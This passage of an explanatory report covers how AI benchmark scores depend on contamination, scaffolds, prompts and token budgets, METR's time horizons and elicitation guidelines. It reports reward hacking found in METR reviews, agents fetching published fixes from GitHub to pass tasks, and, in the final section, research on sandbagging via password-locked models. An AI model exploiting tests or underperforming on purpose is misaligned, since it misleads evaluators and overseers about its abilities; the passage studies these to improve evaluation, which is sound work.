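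The gap does not include the gain from practice, s. Spiesberger and colleagues demonstrated this by splitting benchmarks in half and training Olmo 3 on copies or rewritten versions of the questions in one half. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, so comparing them afterwards would have shown no gap. On MBPP, training on exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the practised half and 9 on the other, so the comparison would have shown only 8 of the 17 points.

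Most of these gains didn't carry over to related benchmarks. The evidence for MuSR is thin because Olmo 3 was already close to guessing on the related test, so it had little skill to build on. Scores on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points when rewritten MuSR questions made up just 4 in every 10,000 training items, which the researchers estimate is a realistic rate. They created these duplicates themselves because they found none for MuSR in the parts of Olmo's data they searched. The result shows that such duplicates can raise scores, but it isn't evidence that published MuSR scores are inflated.

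Researchers disagree about whether this kind of practice is a fault. Students prepare for exams with past papers, and their results are still accepted as real. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024, cited by Spiesberger and colleagues) call it "training on the test task" and don't regard it as malpractice. Qin and colleagues distinguish practising on similar questions from training on the test items themselves. *Benchmark Contamination* is stricter and counts even new questions as contaminated if they follow a very familiar template. It points to models that do well on newly written word problems but often fail when someone changes the names or numbers or adds an irrelevant clause.

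The stricter view seems right when a benchmark is named for a general ability. If training for MuSR helps a model only with questions like MuSR's, the higher score is little evidence of better reasoning. But a firm that wants a model for one narrow kind of task has no reason to mind that the model was trained on it. The training does become a problem when the firm compares two models and only one was trained for the test. New questions in the same style would still favour that model, so the firm would need to test both on a different benchmark of the same ability or on its own work.

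## One model, different prompts and scaffolds

Even a firm that writes fresh questions must choose a prompt and, for an agent, a scaffold. Researchers measure how much those choices matter by keeping the model and tasks fixed and changing only the prompt or scaffold.

### What a scaffold supplies

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. It can't open a file or run a test, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. A scaffold can add the following parts, most of which come from a list by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues in *Just a Wrapper?*

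| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Tools | Let the model run commands, edit files or search the web |
| Context management | Shortens the conversation so that it fits in the context window, the most text a model can take in at once |
| Memory | Stores notes outside the conversation and brings them back later |
| Planning prompts | Ask the model for a plan and remind it of the plan |
| Retries and checks | Send errors back to the model, or ask it to criticise its own work |
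| Voting and selection | Collect several answers and keep the most common or the best |
| Calls to other models | Give part of the job to another model or another copy |

The SymPy task described earlier, in which a function leaves out the solution x = 0, can show how a bare scaffold differs from a fuller one. mini-SWE-agent is a bare scaffold whose only tool is a command line. It sends the model the issue and some brief instructions, and the model replies with a command, perhaps a search for `nthroot_mod`. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends it all back. The model might then open the file, change the faulty lines and try the example from the issue. Once zero appears among the solutions, the model ends the attempt. Researchers call this cycle of reasoning, acting and observing ReAct.

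mini-SWE-agent never shortens the conversation, so an attempt that outgrows the context window simply stops. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, saw this end 11 of 45 attempts at hard tasks by the open model Qwen3.8-27B, though mostly on tasks that the model also failed in other scaffolds.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a fuller scaffold. On the SymPy task, it would first prompt the model for a plan, then repeat the current plan on every turn. It would provide separate tools for searching, reading and editing files. After each edit, and before any test ran, an automatic checker would report mistakes to the model, such as an undefined name left by a typo. If the conversation grew long, the scaffold would replace old tool output with short stubs and, if that wasn't enough, have the model summarise the oldest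 part. If the model kept repeating the same call, the scaffold would send it a reminder.

Both scaffolds may well lead to the same edit when a fix is only a few lines. Fan and colleagues switched scaffold parts on and off for three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model to see which parts matter. Planning raised the success rate of the weaker models, which otherwise often stopped before trying an edit. For the stronger ones, it mainly cut costs because they did less redundant checking afterwards. Separate file tools helped models that were poor at using a command line, while the others did about as well without them and were cheaper to run that way.

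Context management mattered most when the context window was small. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a model a window of 20,480 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The model solved 72 of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a scaffold that shortened old tool output and intervened when the agent stalled, compared with 43 without those features. Fan and colleagues found that the benefit of context management faded as they widened the window from 32,000 tokens to 128,000.

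### How far a scaffold moves the score

Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points, and it considers the scaffold the biggest influence on an agent's score. Even the software that connects the scaffold to the model can matter. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, between its own interface and the common one modelled on OpenAI's.

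Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled comparison and published predictions beforehand. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace gave 139 of them to five models, three times each, in three scaffolds. The first was ReAct. In the second, the model switched between the roles of planner, actor and progress reviewer. In the third, it wrote a complete plan before it could use any tools, then carried it out in a new conversation.

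A software fault crashed many of the Claude models' attempts, mostly in the two structured scaffolds, so Starace analysed the results with and without the crashed attempts. The table gives the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold. Level 2 questions are harder than Level 1 ones.

| Model | Level 1, crashes excluded | Level 2, crashes excluded | Level 2, crashes counted as failures |
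|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point gap assumes that the crashed attempts would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest. If they would all have failed anyway, the gap is 14 points. The scaffolds also had different tools, so the gap isn't purely an effect of the loop. The ReAct version had a web browser where the others had a search tool, and it had no text editor. The smallest gaps may be mostly chance, since the best of three scores will beat the worst even when the scaffolds are equally good.

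Starace had predicted that planning first would help most on questions with attached documents. Of the ten combinations of model and level, one supported the prediction, four contradicted it and five were inconclusive. The supporting result disappeared once Starace excluded the crashes. The prediction failed, but the test was weak because only 16 questions had such attachments, and on the harder ones Gemini and GPT-5.5 already scored 100% in ReAct, so planning could not raise their scores.

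### Scaffolds against models

Gundlach and colleagues compared the effects of scaffold and model on scores for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs models in more than one scaffold on several benchmarks. After they allowed for the benchmark and the cost of each run, the scaffold explained more of the remaining variation in scores than the model did. In the most extreme cases, switching scaffolds gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost.

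The comparison depends heavily on the data, most of which compares scaffolds designed for one benchmark with a single general-purpose scaffold that makes the model do everything by writing Python. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a different baseline would give different results. A poor general-purpose scaffold would make scaffolds as a whole look more important. Controlling for cost probably also removes some of the model's contribution, because better models tend to cost more to run.

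*The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) reports a median gap of 15.6 points across 64 pairs of results in which one model ran in two scaffolds. The pairs aren't a controlled sample. They come from public leaderboards, mostly the same one, and each is a snapshot that includes chance variation between runs. For the SWE-bench leaderboards, Donahue compared each model's lowest-scoring system with its highest-scoring one, which makes the gap as wide as possible. Donahue also classed one scaffold, CORE-Agent, as purpose-built in one comparison and generic in another. The median is therefore a poor estimate of how much a typical change of scaffold would change a model's score.

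OpenAI's o4-mini has the largest gap in the set, 48 points, with scores of 6% and 54%. The 6% score may mean that the scaffold barely worked with the model. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

Liu and Han added a control that most earlier studies lacked, which was to run the same model in the same scaffold again. They tested seven models in mini-SWE-agent and two full products, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. On the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, they counted how many results changed from pass to fail or the reverse:

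| What changed between two runs | Tasks with a different result (median) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The scaffold | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

No scaffold led consistently. On the larger set of easier tasks, eight of the 12 comparisons between two scaffolds ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. This suggests that the model matters more than the scaffold, the opposite of what Gundlach and colleagues found. However, Liu and Han compared three mature coding scaffolds on repository tasks, not specialist scaffolds with a generalist one. They also kept the agents offline. In early runs with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts had fetched the published fix from GitHub. In other studies, some scaffolds could score higher partly because they give the model better access to the answers.

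There were exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on the larger set, probably because OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue when a length limit cuts off its reply. But on the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. A team that had tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how well OpenCode works with the other.

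The scaffold could still greatly affect the cost. With the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends 800. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a more extreme case from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one scaffold and 57.8% in another, and the lower-scoring scaffold used about 65 times as many input tokens.

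### Prompts and answer formats

Changing the prompt can change a score even when the scaffold stays the same. On the multiple-choice half of the bar exam, it changed GPT-4's score by nearly 9 points. Telling an agent that a large improvement is possible can also help. In one kind of optimisation task, an agent has to work out which poems a hidden judge scores highly. It writes instructions for a second model, which produces the poems, and sees a limited number of the judge's scores. Telling GPT-5.5 that the task was learnable and that near-perfect scores were possible raised its result from 0.133 to 0.412 on a normalised scale. Claude Opus 4.6 also improved, without using more of the judge's scores.

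Without the hint, the agents had apparently settled too soon for mediocre instructions. But they also learned from the hint that a score of about 4 was far from the best and that about 9 was within reach. An engineer who asks an agent to speed up a program usually doesn't know how much faster it could be, so can't give a similar hint.

The format of the answer matters as well. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reports an average of 85.4% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic subjects, when the models chose from a list of answers. When they had to write their own answers to the same questions, the average was 76.2%. Lucky guesses could explain about half of that drop. Suppose that a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses at random among four options on the rest. Its multiple-choice score is then

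K + (1 − K)/4

A score of 85.4% gives a K of 80.5%, so guessing accounts for 4.9 of the 9.2 points. The rest may come from eliminating wrong options, recognising an answer the model couldn't have produced unaided, or errors in grading the written answers.

Changing the format doesn't always lower the score. On a test of bias, the share of answers graded as safe rose from 83% to 99.2% when the models wrote their own answers. Scores on a separate test of factual recall hardly changed.

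A change in question format can also be mistaken for an effect of the scaffold. The same study tested a scaffold that splits each question into parts for several copies of the model, and scores on safety benchmarks fell by 7.3 points. The scaffold had dropped nearly all the answer options when it divided the work, and restoring them recovered between 40% and 89% of the loss.

Results can differ even when testers use the same prompt style. In late 2024, government institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested the same model on the GSM8K maths problems, using eight solved examples and chain-of-thought prompting. They got different scores and traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer and how long a reply it allowed.

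### A common scaffold or a tuned one

Testing models in the same scaffold removes one difference between them, but the choice of scaffold can still decide which model wins. On the harder GAIA questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Opus 4.7 by about 69% to 56% in Starace's ReAct scaffold. In the scaffold with the planner, actor and rater, Opus won by 84% to 75% if crashed attempts are excluded. If they count as failures, Gemini wins in both scaffolds.

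Gundlach and colleagues measured such reversals with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Leaving ties aside, the chance that two randomly chosen models keep their order is

(1 + τ)/2

On GAIA, the rank correlation (τ) between two scaffolds was 0.17, so the chance that both ranked a given pair of models in the same order was about 58%, not much better than a coin toss. On most of the other benchmarks, the rankings were moderately consistent between scaffolds.

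Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent usually good enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best models can do. To find a model's maximum ability, Gundlach and colleagues would try several scaffolds and take the best score.

Taking the best score introduces a bias, because the winner probably also had some luck. If k scaffolds are really equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of σ, the best score will on average exceed the true one by

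cₖ · σ

where cₖ is about 0.85 for three scaffolds and 1.16 for five. Liu and Han cite reruns on SWE-bench Verified with standard deviations above 1.5 points. At 1.5, the best of five would gain about 1.7 points from luck alone. Running the winner again and reporting only the new score would remove that bias, though not any overfitting, which shows only when the scaffold meets tasks that its engineers haven't seen.

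Even a scaffold that a developer built for its own models doesn't always work better than others. METR (2026) compared scaffolds by time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. Opus 4.5 did not do clearly better in Claude Code than in METR's simple ReAct scaffold, and GPT-5 did not do clearly better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's Triframe, in which copies of the model propose and rate each action. Claude Code and Codex are designed for people who check in during the work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although the runs had no user.

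*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared developers' own scaffolds with a neutral one on 80 tasks that the models were very unlikely to have seen. The choice of scaffold changed the average scores of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 by only 1.25 points each, in opposite directions. But with Anthropic's scaffold, Opus 4.8 scored 9 points lower on the 61 repository tasks and 24 points higher on the 19 contest problems than it did with the neutral one. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so the result needs a separate test. If it holds up, the choice of tasks can determine which scaffold looks better.

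Developers often don't say which approach they took. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) describes a week in which four companies released models. The published coding scores made Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 look better than GPT-6 and far better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Marie complains that such announcements give very little information about the scaffold, prompts or tools.

### Whether scaffolds matter less for better models

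A capable model might plan its own work and manage with a command line, as the stronger models in Fan and colleagues' experiment did. Claude Opus 5.5's similar scores in three scaffolds also suggest this. It solved 36 or 37 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) analyses tests by Ramp, a business software company, which ran 13 models in their developers' scaffolds and in a generic one. GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points in the generic scaffold, while the more capable Claude Fable 5.2 lost 0.4 and Opus 5.5 gained 3.4. Overall, more capable models lost less, but the trend explains only 30% of the variation, and a trend at least this strong would turn up by chance about one time in 20. Meta's Muse Wonder lost only 0.8 points, although it scored almost the same as Terra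 on a general intelligence index.

On easy benchmarks, a gap may also be small because there is little room to improve. On the larger set of SWE-bench Verified tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 95.1% in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. If that 2-point difference is real, the model failed nearly 30% fewer tasks in Claude Code.

Starace's results are the best evidence on the other side. Scaffolds mattered less for the stronger Claude models on the easier GAIA questions, where the gap between scaffolds fell from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. But on the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap, excluding crashes. However, Starace had switched off the models' reasoning mode, in which they reason at length before acting, and a scaffold that makes a model plan may partly make up for its absence. When Liu and Han switched off reasoning for the small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score fell by 11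 points in mini-SWE-agent but not in the two fuller scaffolds. The drop amounts to about five tasks out of 45, so this is only weak evidence.

Donahue also found no decline in the gap between scaffolds, which grew slightly with model ability. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, Claude Code's lead over CORE-Agent rose from 18 points with Sonnet 4 to 36 with Opus 4.5. This evidence has the same weaknesses as the leaderboard data described above, and it covers only models released by late 2025.

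For the strongest models on ordinary coding tasks, the choice between good scaffolds now seems to affect the score little. The evidence for other kinds of work is thinner and more mixed. Training could make the choice matter more again. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust each to suit the other. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on examples from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when run in another.

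## How much computing a test allows, and what a low score proves

Even in a good scaffold, a model has to stop when it uses up its token budget. Evaluators set budgets, or similar limits on steps, time or spending, to keep tests affordable. A failed attempt may therefore mean the model couldn't do the task, or only that the evaluator stopped it too soon.

Until recently the distinction seldom mattered. Models lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes, so they mostly still failed when given a larger computing budget. Work by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that this changed with the models of late 2025.

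### Hacking exercises with larger budgets

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests that AISI and the security company Irregular had each run on their own private hacking exercises. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a 10-million-token limit would have made those tasks appear beyond the models' ability.

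Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points:

success rate = a + b · log₂(B)

Here B is the token budget, b is the gain per doubling, and a sets the starting level. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so b is about 5.4 points. Reaching 40% would take 3.6 times as many tokens again, or about 180 million, if the line didn't flatten first.

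Single attempts were still cheap. At the 50-million limit they cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each. To judge whether a larger budget is worth paying for, Irregular proposes the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. An invented example with ten attempts shows how it behaves:

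| Spending limit per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 | $20 | $20 |
| $10 | 5 | $80 | $16 |
| $50 | 6 | $260 | $43 |

If the limit is very low, nearly all the money goes on attempts that stop too soon, and if it is very high, most goes on attempts that had already gone wrong. AISI suggests looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success, which here is $10. That suits someone paying for results, but it misses the sixth success, so an evaluator who needs to know the most a model can do should set a higher limit.

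AISI had too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely, and it couldn't say how much of the gain came from the scaffold. It also didn't know whether this applied outside hacking. METR's results suggested the finding might not hold for all software tasks.

### Seven benchmarks

AISI's researchers took up that question in June. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five public benchmarks and reused earlier results from two sets of hacking exercises, which brought the total to 12 models. The six were three generations each of Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 series, released between May 2025 and March 2026. All ran in the same ReAct scaffold, with three changes from the usual test:

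- Each attempt on the public benchmarks had a budget of 5 million to 30 million tokens.
- When the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary, which is called context compaction.
- The model could submit up to 999 answers. An attempt ended early if three in a row were essentially the same.

In half of the attempts, the scaffold showed the model whether each answer was right; in the other half, it showed only that the answer had been saved. The table compares scores at the largest budget in common use with scores at the new limit, averaged over the six models and both conditions. The last column, calculated from the others, gives each gain divided by the number of times the budget doubled.

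| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
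| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Terminal-Bench's budget rose by only a third, which is why it looks insensitive to computing in the fourth column. Per doubling of the budget, its scores rose almost as much as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems. Its gain of 11.7 points amounts to less than one and a half problems, and the gain varied a great deal between models.

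HealthBench is the clear case where extra computing did not help. Its budget grew 625-fold, but every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Models answering its medical questions had no tools and nothing to check their answers against, whereas a coding agent can run its code and see what breaks. McFadyen and colleagues add that the scaffold or the grading model may also have hidden some improvement.

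Scores on SWE-Bench Pro also levelled off, perhaps because little was left to gain. More tokens don't help with a task whose tests reject correct answers, and OpenAI's audit had judged only 66% to 73% of the benchmark's tasks sound. The six models averaged about 67% at the largest budget, which is within that range.

The measured gain from a larger budget depends on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The paper's table shows gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 points because it starts from the largest budgets that other testers use. Both are accurate, but a reader who saw only one would misjudge how much an ordinary software score leaves out.

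### Extra tokens and extra chances

A larger budget also gave the models more chances to submit an answer. Their best answers scored higher than their first ones, with gains ranging from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25 points when the scaffold gave models feedback on whether they were right, and 9 points when it didn't.

Feedback like that is realistic for programming, where programmers can run tests and keep trying when one fails. Someone who asks a model a hard chemistry question usually has no such signal. McFadyen and colleagues also gave credit if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. Scores fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made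 it worse, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro.

An evaluator can also split the same budget among several attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average score was 42% with one long attempt and 61% when a task counted as solved if any of ten short attempts succeeded. On FrontierMath, splitting the budget added only 3 points, and it lowered the scores of three of the newer models because each short attempt ran out of tokens before making real progress.

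### Why newer models gain more

McFadyen and colleagues separated progress between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two of its attempts. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks the researchers could analyse this way. They were more reliable on all but HealthBench, and more efficient on four of the six.

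Greater reach is what makes the budget matter. The tasks that only newer models can solve tend to be long, and long tasks need more tokens. AISI looked for the cheapest successful attempt at each of 289 software and hacking tasks, and found that the tokens required grew roughly as

tokens ∝ (time a skilled person needs)ᵏ

with k between about 0.7 and 1. A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. An older model loses little, since it would have failed them anyway, but a newer one loses tasks it could have finished.

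A larger token budget can greatly increase a model's measured ability. AISI estimates the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If the budget had been the only obstacle, increasing it twentyfold should have made the tasks they could complete at least twenty times longer. They were only seven times longer, so the models also failed many long tasks for other reasons.

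A fixed cap on computing distorts the measured pace of progress as well as the measured level of ability. Suppose an older model can complete half-hour tasks on the small budget and one-hour tasks on the large one, and a model released a year later can complete 2-hour tasks on the small budget and 14-hour tasks on the large one. On the small budget, task length has doubled twice, or once every 6 months. On the large budget, it has doubled 3.8 times, or about once every 3 months.

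AISI found this pattern in its own data, where the trend among models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller. These figures are averages, and newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

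### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the longest horizon among public models at up to 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that pace, a horizon grows about tenfold in a year.

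METR introduced the measure in March 2025. For most tasks, it paid professionals to do the work and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Models attempted the same tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then fitted a curve for each model:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon the odds are even, so the left side is zero and

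t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

The 27 hours measure the difficulty of a task, though readers can easily mistake them for how long a model can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

A 50% chance of success is also too low for most work. If each doubling of a task's length halves the odds of success, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours is 80% reliable on tasks of just under 7 hours, 90% on 3-hour tasks and 99% on tasks of about 16 minutes. The halving is only an assumption for illustration. METR publishes an 80% horizon alongside the 50% one, but considers 99% reliability too hard to measure with its tasks.

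Even at the threshold length, the chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a task in the mixed group may work, but retrying one in the always-fail group wastes money.

The human times come from people new to the task, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. An employee who knows the codebase might finish a "27-hour" task much sooner. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic grading, unlike most jobs. In the November update, METR tried some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse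 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How firm the hours are

The horizons of the strongest models are very uncertain, because few tasks are long enough to test them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but she doesn't take the 12 hours literally. In May METR began warning that its set of tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and the November update added much longer tasks.

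The human times are uncertain too. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks that were supposed to take 8 hours or more, and METR estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in each version of the analysis, since an error that stretches all the horizons equally doesn't change their growth rate.

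Changing the tasks affects the measured growth rate. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and one version of GPT-4's fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

Equal multiples of a time horizon may not be equal progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

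Like any other score, a horizon depends on elicitation. METR picks a scaffold for each model using a small practice set, runs every task in the main set six times, and checks whether the model had enough tokens. People also review suspicious successes for reward hacking, in which a model gets credit by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. OpenAI says the horizon of its own GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR discounted such successes.

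### When a low score is the convenient result

Developers usually want to show their models at their best, but in a safety test they have the opposite incentive. If a model does badly on dangerous tasks, the company can release it sooner and with fewer restrictions. The easiest way to get a low score is to put little effort into elicitation. A small budget, a clumsy scaffold or an unfixed bug will lower the score even if nobody cheats.

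Even an accurate low success rate may not be reassuring. If each attempt costs $10 and 5% succeed, a success costs $200 on average, which many attackers could afford. AISI also warns that a larger budget could push a model past a threshold that changes a risk assessment, as in its example of a success rate rising from 5% to 30%.

METR's guidelines of March 2024 were an early attempt to say how hard an evaluator should try. They were written for tests of autonomous ability, and they ask the evaluator to give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, then improve the set-up on practice tasks. After that, the evaluator reads the failures and sorts them into three kinds:

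| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off the instructions | Fixes it and reruns the task, or counts the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Tries to improve it on the practice tasks, then lets remaining failures stand |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treats it as spurious, or tries a fix on the practice tasks and accepts what remains |

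The first row is included because a determined user, or someone who stole the model, could easily fix such a fault. The guidelines also list it as a warning sign if the evaluator's choice of runs to exclude lowers the total score. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.

METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method when it published the guidelines, and described its advice as reasoned guesswork. Parts of the advice have since become harder to follow. Reading every failed run is feasible for a few dozen short attempts, but measuring a time horizon now takes about 1,000 runs, and METR uses language models and keyword searches to pick out the ones that people should check for reward hacking. The guidelines also mostly took the token budget as given, whereas AISI now tests models at several budgets and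 checks whether larger budgets still let them do more.

No single document has replaced the guidelines. METR still separates practice tasks from test tasks, and AISI published its protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025. METR now relies on more than test scores for the most capable models. Its assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026) drew mainly on one machine-learning task, a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in and an interview with a researcher there. METR concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. This approach can detect abilities that a fixed set of tasks would miss, but it depends more on what the developer chooses to tell METR. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

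### Matching the test to the claim

OpenAI's guidance of May 2026 starts from the claim that an evaluator wants to support. It distinguishes three:

| Claim | Set-up | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible scaffold, tools and budget that "a capable user would reasonably use" | The set-up, effort, tokens, cost and time, and why they are a fair stand-in for the claimed ability |
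| One model is better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared scaffold or a fixed set chosen beforehand | The shared set-up, the cost for each model and known limitations |
| The safeguards are sufficient | The strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question | The safeguards tested, the method of attack, and the effort and budget allowed |

The middle row shows how a sound benchmark score can be poor evidence of safety. If two models both score 10% on a dangerous task with the same scaffold and a modest computing budget, the comparison may be fair, but the test has not shown that either model is incapable of the task.

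OpenAI also asks evaluators to report anything that could have distorted the score, such as refusals in safety tests. A model that refuses half of the dangerous tasks and solves 40% of the others scores 20%, but someone who found a way around the refusals might get it to solve 40% of them all. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure". The company's own models are the ones being tested, but most of its guidance makes a convenient low score harder to defend.

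### Recovering hidden abilities

Models can also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) examined whether fine-tuning, a short round of further training, would recover an ability that a model conceals. They trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They could then compare how well each model did with the password to how much of that ability an evaluator would recover without it.

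Training on a few good worked examples was often enough to restore the full ability. It could also unlock other abilities hidden behind the same password, or even different ones. When the researchers had no examples and could only grade the model's answers, they could still often restore the ability with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers.

Later studies hid models' abilities in ways that were harder to undo. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) found that prompting could recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning worked for their most resistant model. In AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. Prompting was unreliable, but training on a single correct example consistently restored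 full performance. Such training sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been trained to underperform.

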